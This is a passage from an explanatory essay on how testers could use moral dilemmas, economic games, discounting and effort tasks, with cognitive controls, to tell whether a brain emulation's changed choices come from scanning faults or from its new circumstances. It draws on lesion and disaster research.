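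Suppose the original person accepts 40% of such hard dilemmas, which is odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 3.1, or 76%, so the emulation would accept about ten of 13 dilemmas instead of five. If each answer were an independent draw, testing the original and the emulation on 13 dilemmas each would reveal this shift a little under half the time, and testing them on 52 each would reveal it about 97% of the time. The true ratio could be much smaller than 4.7, because the estimate comes from six patients and only just reached statistical significance.

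These patients would have passed all the easy scenarios, where almost everybody rejects the proposed act, such as injuring a child for money. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules about harm and welfare, which they still knew. A questionnaire about right and wrong might therefore miss the fault too.

Later studies found that patients with vmPFC damage accept more sacrifices whether the harm is direct or not, according to Messimeris and colleagues, who regard the effect on moral judgment as well established. The patients also judge actions mainly by their results. Another review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that they tend to ignore intentions, so they judge failed attempts and accidents abnormally. The battery could include a few pairs of stories in which one person tries to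 poison a friend and fails, while another poisons a friend by mistake.

### Giving, punishing and trusting

Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, had six vmPFC patients play dictator, ultimatum and trust games. The patients gave less than the comparison group and were less trustworthy. The researchers then fitted a single model to each person's play across the games. In the usual form of such a model, a division of money is worth

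own payoff − envy × (how far behind one is) − guilt × (how far ahead one is)

If a player has 100 points to divide, keeping everything is worth 100 − 100 × guilt, and sharing equally is worth 50. Someone whose guilt parameter is 0.6 therefore shares, and someone at 0.4 keeps everything. The patients were significantly insensitive to guilt. A changed belief or extra noise could also make someone look selfish, but the patients had normal expectations of other people, and their choices were not simply noisier. This is therefore the best evidence I know of that economic games can detect a motivational error, though it is based on six people.

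Responses to unfair offers are a less dependable sign. In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) showed people 22 proposed splits of $10. Patients with vmPFC damage rejected the most unfair splits more often than the comparison groups did. In *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010) compared the patients' answers with those of male prisoners, whose answers overall resembled those of healthy adults in earlier studies.

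| Offer out of $10 | Seven vmPFC patients accepted | 47 prisoners accepted | Six low-anxiety psychopaths among them accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 62% | 83% | 63% |
| $2 | 26% | 56% | 17% |
| $1 | 5% | 52% | 10% |

Koenigs and Tranel attribute the patients' rejections to poorly regulated emotion, though an emulation that answered the same way might seem to have acquired stronger principles about fairness. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman also note that the vmPFC patients in Krajbich and colleagues' study gave away an average of only 9% of the money in the dictator game, which doesn't suggest strong principles about fairness.

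*The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that the patients seem to feel too little about the dilemmas and too much about the offers, so a general loss of emotion can't explain both. It adds that only the offers involved real money. According to Messimeris and colleagues, one study found normal rejection rates when the cash was immediately available, and another found vmPFC patients more willing than others to accept unfair offers. Testers should therefore count either a rise or a fall in rejections as a departure from the baseline, and pay the original and the emulation in the same way.

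A fault can also make someone look nicer. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, vmPFC patients sent more money to their partners than comparison participants did. The groups did not differ on a gamble with no partner. The comparison participants were warier of people than of a random mechanism, and the patients had lost that distinction. A gamble with the same payoffs as the trust game would let testers check whether the original and the emulation each make that distinction.

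### Patience after brain damage

Damage to the frontal lobes can also make people less patient. Sellitto (2010), in *Myopic discounting of future rewards after medial orbitofrontal damage in humans*, found steeper discounting of money, discount vouchers and food in patients with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC. Like healthy people, the patients still waited more readily for money than for food, so they weren't simply taking whatever came first.

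Other studies of vmPFC damage found no change in discounting, and most were very small. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a larger region that includes the vmPFC, along with 17 people with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people. Judging from their figures, the people with medial prefrontal damage discounted more steeply than the healthy group by about 0.7 standard deviations, which differences in apathy or depression did not explain. They were no less certain of their preferences. But the people with damage elsewhere also discounted more steeply than the healthy group, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and were less certain of their preferences.

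Some brain injuries are associated with greater patience. Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2016), in *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage*, found that patients with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, discounted delayed rewards less than healthy people did. An unusually patient emulation could therefore be faulty too.

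Su and colleagues also found a change that the planned battery would miss. Participants learned the choices of two supposed strangers, one more impulsive than themselves and one more patient, and then repeated the discounting task. A computer had generated both sets of choices. The choices of people with medial prefrontal damage shifted further towards the impulsive stranger's than those of healthy people did. An emulation might match the original on every task but be much easier to influence. The original could complete this procedure once, at the end of the seventh visit, so that it couldn't affect the main discounting record.

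### Addiction, serotonin and depression

People with addictions often act by evening against what they wanted that morning. *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) combined studies comparing their patience with other people's. Across all 64 comparisons, the addicted groups discounted delayed rewards only 0.15 standard deviations more steeply, but that figure was dominated by a few huge surveys with one to three questions. Without those surveys, the difference was 0.58 across 57 comparisons covering 3,329 people. It was 0.61 for people with a clinical diagnosis and 0.45 for others, such as heavy drinkers without one. These figures may be slightly too high because null results went unpublished.

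Addiction seems to be linked to moral choices as well. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that 20 people dependent on alcohol accepted more sacrifices in moral dilemmas than 20 matched controls. None of these comparisons shows that addiction changed anyone, since impatient people, for example, may be more likely to become addicted.

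Drug experiments can avoid that problem by testing the same person with and without the drug, much as testers would compare an original with its emulation. One method lowers the body's supply of tryptophan, which the body uses to make the brain chemical serotonin. *Coping with bargains in the ultimatum game* cites studies that found a direct relation between this depletion and how often people reject offers. If those findings are right, a temporary chemical change can alter how a person responds to unfairness, and an error in modelling serotonin might do the same in an emulation.

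Depression, which reduces people's interest in things they used to enjoy, is the main case in which a choice task failed to detect a fault of motivation. Chung, Kadlec and colleagues (2017), in *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, gave 65 people with major depression and 33 without it a version of the Holt and Laury lottery list on up to four visits, about five and a half weeks apart. Attitudes to risk were almost the same in both groups. The depressed group's choices were about 0.4 standard deviations less consistent, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither risk attitude nor consistency was related to the severity of symptoms, including loss of pleasure. Many participants' symptoms eased during the study, but their choices didn't change with them.

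A lottery list could thus miss a serious loss of interest in life. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that their task stated all the odds and gave no feedback. Earlier studies had found that depressed people had weaker responses when they received a reward or had to learn from one. Most of the planned battery also describes the options and gives no feedback.

A learning task would fill part of the gap. In reversal learning, one of two pictures usually earns a reward until, without warning, the other one does. Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC patients are consistently poor at following the switch, a firmer result than those for lotteries or discounting. Testers could use new pictures each time so that the original can't just remember the answer. Poor performance would be a reason to suspect a fault of motivation, but it could come from either indifference to the reward or a fault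 in learning, and the task can't show which.

### From a group to one emulation

A difference of 0.6 standard deviations means that the average person with an addiction discounts more steeply than about 73% of the comparison group. But if we picked one person from each group at random, the addicted person would be the less patient one only about two times in three.

For one person tested once before and once after, the smallest detectable change on a discounting task is about 1.6 standard deviations. The table shows how often testers would detect true shifts of various sizes on a measure with a reliability of 0.67, if errors are independent between sessions.

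| True shift | One session each | Four sessions each | Six sessions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 SD | 11% | 31% | 44% |
| 1.0 SD | 23% | 69% | 85% |
| 1.5 SD | 45% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2.0 SD | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |

An emulation that had become as impatient as the average person with an addiction would probably pass a discounting task, even if it and the original each completed six sessions. If the original completed six sessions and the emulation an unlimited number, testers would still miss the shift about a quarter of the time. The task can therefore catch a large loss of patience in one person, but it can't reliably catch a loss the size of the average difference between people with and without an addiction.

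Combining measures would make a fault easier to detect. Suppose a fault lowers patience and giving and raises the acceptance of sacrifice, each by 0.6 standard deviations, and each measure is as reliable as discounting. With four sessions each, the chance of detecting the combined shift is about 73%, compared with 31% for one measure. The testers would have to name the three directions beforehand, because if they looked for a striking combination of shifts afterwards, they would find one in many sound emulations.

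The averages may also hide large changes in a few individuals. If a third of patients had shifted by 1.8 standard deviations and the rest not at all, the average would still be 0.6, and the battery would detect nearly all of those who had changed. These studies can't show whether this happened, because the patients took the tests only after their injuries. Two of the six patients in Koenigs and colleagues' dilemma study had lost tissue in operations to remove tumours. Patients waiting for such an operation could complete the battery beforehand and again some months later. This would be the closest available rehearsal for testing an emulation, though an imperfect one, because a slow-growing tumour may already have altered their choices or given the brain time to compensate.

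### Paying for a reward with effort

Apathy, a loss of the drive to act, poses a similar problem. An apathetic person may still prefer £100 to £50 and rate friendship as important, but not get out of the chair for either. Effort-based choice tasks test this by offering a small reward for little work or a larger one for more. The hyperbolic formula can be adapted, with effort E in place of delay:

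V = A / (1 + hE)

The parameter h is the person's sensitivity to effort. If the person can earn £2 for copying out digits for 5 minutes or £6 for 30 minutes, the two offers are equally attractive at an h of 0.13 per minute, and someone with a higher h takes the 5-minute job. Both options should end at the same time, with rest filling any remaining time, or the choice would also measure patience. The testers should also set the work as a share of the most each participant can manage. Otherwise an emulation that copied digits slowly would seem unmotivated.

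The evidence for adding an effort task is thin. Messimeris and colleagues found little data on vmPFC damage and effort-based choice, and preliminary results suggest that the region may not be critical for it. In a related task that measured how fast people moved their eyes for different rewards, vmPFC damage had a moderate effect. Damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, structures deep in the brain, had a far larger effect, and those patients no longer adjusted their effort to the reward at all. An effort task might therefore catch a fault that dilemmas and giving games would miss, and vice versa. The task should require people to do the work they choose, since how hard they work may reveal more than the choice itself.

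### Faults of memory and understanding that look like changed values

A cognitive error can shift choices too. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to both hippocampi, the structures on each side of the brain that people need for forming memories. The patients accepted fewer sacrifices than the comparison group, the opposite of the vmPFC pattern. Judged only by their dilemma scores, they might seem to have become more scrupulous. Their skin responses also showed more emotional arousal, so the damage may have affected what they felt as well as what they could remember or picture.

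Comparisons of two kinds of dementia suggest that people's choices can sometimes help to tell the causes apart. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia changes people's conduct early, while Alzheimer's disease typically begins with memory loss. *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia* reports that frontotemporal patients discounted delayed rewards more steeply than both Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The Alzheimer's patients were more impatient than healthy people only after looking at upsetting pictures. However, another study found no difference between the groups.

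Cognitive controls have to cover both general ability and the particular task. Koenigs and colleagues' dilemma study is a good model for the first. Their patients took tests of intelligence, memory, verbal comprehension, flexible card sorting and the ability to hold back a response, and completed a questionnaire on depression. The results also show that researchers can use the phrase "intact reasoning" loosely. Two of the six patients had poor general memory, with scores of 59 and 74 where 100 is average, and a third patient failed the card-sorting test. Such exceptions might be acceptable when describing a group, but an emulation has to pass the tests as an individual.

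For the second, each task needs items that make the same demands without involving the preference. Koenigs and colleagues used 18 scenarios with no moral content. If an emulation answers those as the original did but differs on the moral ones, poor reading is unlikely to be the cause. After a few of the dilemmas, testers could also ask how many people were in danger and what the action would do to them. A short version of the questionnaire on social and moral norms that Khemiri and colleagues used would show whether the emulation still knows what most people consider wrong. If it knows the rule but no longer cares about it, that would suggest a motivational error.

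The test of impatience needs its own control, because people may discount the future steeply if they can't picture it. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, 12 patients with vmPFC damage discounted more steeply than 41 healthy people, but both groups became more patient when asked to imagine personal events at the time of each later payment. Testers could give the original and the emulation some choices with these prompts and some without. If the emulation matched the original only with prompts, trouble thinking about the future unprompted would be a better first guess than a new attitude to money.

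Cognitive scores also have margins of error, so an emulation could lose a good deal of memory and still appear to match. These tests therefore need several sessions, as the choice tasks do.

### Reading the two sets of results together

In this table, "match" means that the emulation's scores fall within the original's own variation between sessions.

| Cognitive tests | Choices | First reading | Similar cases in people | What to do next |
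|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | No fault found, though a modest shift or an untested motive could have escaped | Depressed people on the lottery list | Add tasks with effort and feedback |
| Match | Shifted in a consistent direction | Motivational error is the leading explanation | vmPFC patients on hard dilemmas and giving | Ask about beliefs and circumstances, then repeat with new items |
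| Match | No shift, but more random | Rewards may matter less, or the cognitive tests may have missed a fault | No clear case | Offer other rewards the original cared about |
| Impaired | Match | Cognitive error, with the tested preferences apparently spared | Alzheimer's patients on discounting, in one study | Check that the answers aren't remembered rules |
| Impaired | Shifted | The cause is uncertain | Patients with hippocampal damage on dilemmas | Simplify the tasks, or repair the cognitive fault and test again |

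An emulation with impaired cognition and shifted choices could also have a motivational error, so the testers should not assume that the impairment caused the shift. Shorter stories, spoken questions and written reminders of the rules would reduce the demands on a poor memory. If the emulation's choices moved back towards the original's as the tasks got easier, the cognitive fault probably caused at least part of the shift. If they did not move, a motivational error would become more likely. The original should also try the simplified versions during the baseline, because easier wording might change even a healthy person's answers.

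## Allowing for changes that come from living as an emulation

An emulation can also choose differently because its life is different. A man who moves from a village to a large city may start locking his door and stop lending out his tools, and nobody would take this as a sign of brain damage. Becoming an emulation is a much bigger change. The emulation's choices could shift through legitimate preference change, which the original would also have shown in the same circumstances, or through fidelity loss, a fault in scanning or modelling. Testers need to know which, because they should try to repair a fault but leave alone a change that any faithful emulation would have made.

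### What the new life should change

Testers can work out some of the effects before the scan, such as the effect of a longer expected lifespan. To the woman in the earlier example, £100 in 180 days was worth £67. Like doubt about the scan, doubt about living to collect the money makes her look more impatient. If she is old enough to have a 10% chance of dying within a year, removing that doubt would lower her k only from 0.0027 to 0.0023, which is usually too small a change to detect in one session of choices.

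Suppose she was healthy when she gave those answers, and a terminal illness has since left her with an even chance of living 180 days. The offer is then worth about £34 to her, and her k comes out at 0.011. Her emulation, with the illness gone, would go back to 0.0027 and look four times as patient. If the emulation thinks the company running it will soon go bankrupt, it would look less patient instead. At each session, the testers should ask how likely the person thinks they are to be around on each payment date.

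Speed has a bigger effect. Linssen and Koene note that, with enough computing power, an emulation could run much faster or slower than real time. At ten times normal speed, it would live through 1,800 days in 180 calendar days. If the woman's emulation discounted that time at her usual rate, £100 promised after the delay would be worth £17 to it. The testers should therefore run it at normal speed during the sessions and the delays.

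Wealth should affect gambles. If people weigh a gamble against everything they own, the most they would pay to avoid a small, fair one is roughly

ρ × variance of the gamble / (2 × wealth)

With a relative risk aversion (ρ) of 2, someone with £1,000 would pay £2.50 to avoid a coin flip to win or lose £50. If they had £10,000, they would pay 25p. Many people don't think about their savings when they face a small gamble, so the real effect of wealth may be weaker.

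The table applies this reasoning to other circumstances, such as back-ups, hardware that somebody else owns and operators who can read an emulation's memories. Linssen and Koene describe some of these circumstances. Nobody can test the table's predictions yet.

| Circumstance | What should shift | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| No hunger or bodily pain | Slightly more patience, and little interest in food as a reward | Choices made for other people |
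| A replaceable body and recent back-ups | More willingness to take physical risks | Lottery lists, giving |
| Longer expected life | More patience, mainly if the original was old or ill | Sliders, dilemmas |
| Little money and rented hardware | More caution with money, less giving, a higher rating for security | Judgments about what other people should do |
| No right to own property | Freer giving, since its own share is worth less to it, but less trust in repayment | Choices between two charities |
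| Operators who can read its memories | More generous and more conventional answers | Memory and comprehension |
| Copies of itself | More willingness to sacrifice itself or a copy | Dilemmas about strangers |

The last column is useful because it can show the testers that their explanation is wrong. A replaceable body could explain why an emulation has become bolder, but not why it has also stopped caring how it divides money between charities. Big events can change some of a person's traits and leave others as they were. In *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase*, researchers found that people from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, kept more distance from others than people elsewhere in China. But the two groups did not differ in how they rated their own attitude to risk, or in a paid game in which each extra box they collected might hide a bomb.

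### What upheaval does to people's preferences

No human being has been through anything much like uploading. The nearest evidence comes from people whose lives changed suddenly, and researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, reviewed this work. These are the numbers of studies of natural disasters that they list under each result:

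| Measure | Rose | Fell | No effect, or no consistent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Impatience | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altruism | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Studies of war and political violence have similarly mixed results. Baumann (2016) collected 58 studies of many kinds of shock and found that about half reported less risk-seeking, a quarter more, and a quarter no effect or a mixed one. Constantino, d’Adda and colleagues (2024) compared people in 64 countries and found that those recently exposed to disasters were more risk-averse, less patient and less prosocial on average. But Kıbrıs, Cesur and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences* that exposure to conflict made people more tolerant of risk and more patient.

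Researchers who study how an event changed people's preferences usually have no answers from before it. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) used a national survey that did. A month or two before the earthquake of March 2011, the survey asked 3,221 people in Japan how much they would pay for an even chance of winning 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and it asked them again 10 or 11 months after the earthquake. Men's risk aversion fell by 5.3% for each tenfold increase in how hard the ground had shaken where they lived, and the change was still there five years later. Women showed no robust change. When the researchers used only the answers from after the earthquake, the effect on men disappeared, possibly because cautious people had tended to live in places with a lower forecast risk of earthquakes.

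How long a change lasts also varies. In *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas found survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami more willing to take risks, but the difference had gone a year later. In *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences*, Kiely and Sugastti (2026) found people in Vietnam more cautious one year after a typhoon and still more cautious up to four years after. *The shadow of the past*, a study of investors, links losing a child to a long-lasting reluctance to hold risky investments, but the link with being physically attacked faded within a few years.

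Marriage, divorce and parenthood have weaker effects on preferences. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences*, matched the choices of 4,282 Dutch adults with official records of these events. Nearly all the effects appeared within a year of the event. Newly divorced people took fewer risks in one of two paid tasks, and called themselves more patient but did not choose more patiently. Only 21 people had divorced that year, so these results are fragile. New parents took more risks in one paid task, whereas new parents in German and Australian panels described themselves as more cautious. One of the German studies found that the caution began before the birth, so an original waiting for a scan might already have started to change. In the Australian panel, Kettlewell (2019), in *Risk preference dynamics around life events*, found that the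 effects were largest close to the event and disappeared with time.

These shifts are too small for a test on one person to detect. The change in Japanese men for each tenfold increase in shaking was about half the average gap between men and women. In the Dutch data that gap was 0.12 to 0.34 standard deviations, depending on the measure, so half of it would be at most 0.17. Even with four sessions each, the smallest detectable change on a typical risk task is more than one standard deviation. Any shift the battery did detect would therefore be far larger than disasters cause on average, which makes a fault in the emulation more plausible. It does so only somewhat, because few of the people in the Japanese survey lived on the flooded coast, averages can hide large changes in individuals, and losing one's body is a bigger event than feeling an earthquake.

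Some changes may also be in beliefs. Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, found that Indonesians who had recently been through a flood or earthquake took fewer risks in games for real money. They attributed this to people expecting more disasters. Testers should therefore ask the emulation what it expects, as in the trust game.

### Changes the original would have disowned

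Even if the testers established that the original person would have changed in the same way, her family could still ask whether she would have wanted to.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. Her examples include having a child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't judge the life by imagining it, and afterwards will judge it with a vampire's tastes. Uploading looks like an extreme case because the first person to be emulated would have no emulation to ask, while prospective parents can at least talk to parents.

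Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), accepts that people's values change and proposes that they decide by giving some weight to the values of their past and future selves as well as their present one. Suppose the original meant her savings to go to a lifeboat charity, and her emulation would rather buy computing time. On a common scale, she rated the gift at 10 and the computing time at 0, while the emulation rates them at 3 and 5. If her values have weight a and the emulation's have weight 1 − a, the gift wins when

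10a + 3(1 − a) > 5(1 − a)

which is true whenever a is more than one sixth. The calculation assumes that the values of two selves fit on one scale, which is contestable. It also leaves open how much weight a past self deserves.

In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because he would regard the man who asked as no longer himself. He makes no allowance for this change of heart, even though it would come from the ordinary process of growing rich and middle-aged and not from a fault in his brain.

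Whether a change is legitimate, in the sense used here, is a separate question from whether the original would have approved of it. For example, a scanning fault could make a miser's emulation generous, and the miser might have welcomed that. Before the scan, the original could write down which changes she would disown, such as losing interest in her brother. That record would help people decide what to do about a change, but it would not be evidence of what caused it.

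### One case, tested five ways

In an invented example, the original averaged 35 degrees on the sliders over six scored visits, with a spread of 3 degrees between sessions. In its third month, her emulation averages 14. Its cognitive scores match hers. It rents its hardware and has enough money left to run for four months. It may be holding on to its money, as she would have done in its position, or it may care less about strangers than she did.

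**Testing at once.** Linssen and Koene argue for giving the first battery directly after the upload, under defined conditions, to pick up the effects of the new hardware before the person's outlook has had time to change. That makes sense for changes that build up slowly, but in several of the human studies the shift was largest soon after the event, which is when the emulation would be tested. Shock could also spoil the answers. An emulation so disoriented that it placed every slider at random would average about 23 degrees, so confusion alone could make the one in our invented case look less generous. It scores 24 on the first day, with contradictory answers, and a coherent 29 on the fifth. The first score is unusable, but the second is within the original's normal range, so whatever lowered the emulation's giving probably happened after the fifth day.

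**Recreating the original's setting.** The testers put the emulation in a simulated copy of the test room, running at normal speed, with a simulated body that has had breakfast. It scores 16, so the body and surroundings are not the main cause. The simulated room can't remove the emulation's knowledge that it is an emulation with four months' money. A more thorough version would start the emulation in that room and let it believe the scan was still to come. The original would have to agree to this deception beforehand, and might then suspect it at every visit.

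**Asking the original to predict.** At her seventh visit, the original set the sliders as she thought she would if she had four months' money left to live on, and scored 27. The emulation scored much lower. Paul's argument gives a reason to doubt the original's prediction, as does people's tendency to be more generous with imaginary money. Her bank statements can help check it. If they show that she cut her donations by two-thirds when she lost her job, she probably underestimated how worry about money affects her.

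**Varying the circumstances.** A trustee now guarantees the emulation's running costs for ten years, and a month later it averages 31. Write its difference from the original as the effect of money worries (M), plus the effect of everything else about its new life (E), plus fidelity loss (F):

without the guarantee: M + E + F = 14 − 35 = −21

with the guarantee: E + F = 31 − 35 = −4

Subtracting gives M = −17, and the remaining 4 degrees are within her ordinary variation. People's preferences do seem to change with their conditions in this way. Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak (2025) found in *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences* that each extra year of low rainfall made Indonesians more likely to be risk-averse and impatient.

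The sum assumes that the effects of faults and circumstances add up. A fault could instead make the emulation overreact to being poor. Its giving would then recover when the money arrived, as a healthy emulation's would, even though the original person's giving would never have dropped to 14. The bank statements are the only evidence here against such a fault.

The testers could also restart a saved state of the emulation with a finer time step. If it still gave little, coarse simulation would be an unlikely cause. This test can't reveal errors already present in the scan, and it requires running a second copy of a person, who would have to consent.

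**Following it over time.** Over the next year, with the guarantee in place, the emulation scores between 30 and 34. Linssen and Koene warn that running for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage a model, and such damage could look like slow adaptation to a new life. But it would be unlikely to mend once the emulation's running costs were covered. In other cases, tracking scores over time is less informative. A lasting shift may not be a fault, since some bereaved parents seem to have changed permanently. A shift may also fade because the emulation has learned to work around a fault.

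Money worries are therefore the best explanation of the drop. Whether the original would have reacted as strongly remains somewhat uncertain.

### When the causes can't be told apart

The guarantee worked as a test because somebody could change the emulation's finances, but some of its circumstances can't be changed, such as being an emulation or, if the scan destroyed the brain, the death of its original. If the emulation loses its desire for nearly everything and scores low on the effort task, the cause could be grief for its old life or a badly modelled dopamine system. In the sum above, E and F always appear together, and changing the emulation's circumstances can't separate them if the relevant part of E is permanent.

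Testing more emulations would help only up to a point. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) suggests thinking of stability as people keeping their rank while events shift them in systematic ways. If ten emulations all became less adventurous but kept their order, the cause might be their shared circumstances or a flaw shared by all ten scans. Finding the same shift in emulations made by two unrelated scanning methods would be better evidence that circumstances caused it, because the methods would be less likely to have the same flaw.

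A shift may be impossible to explain because it is too small to measure. For example, if the original shift were 5 degrees and the ordinary variation were 3 degrees, the testers would learn nothing from removing money worries.

In these cases the testers should report that they don't know the cause. They should also hesitate to adjust the model to make its answers match the baseline. If the change was legitimate, the adjustment would remove something the emulation had come to care about for reasons the original might have shared. Both the original's written wishes and the emulation's own wishes should count in that decision.
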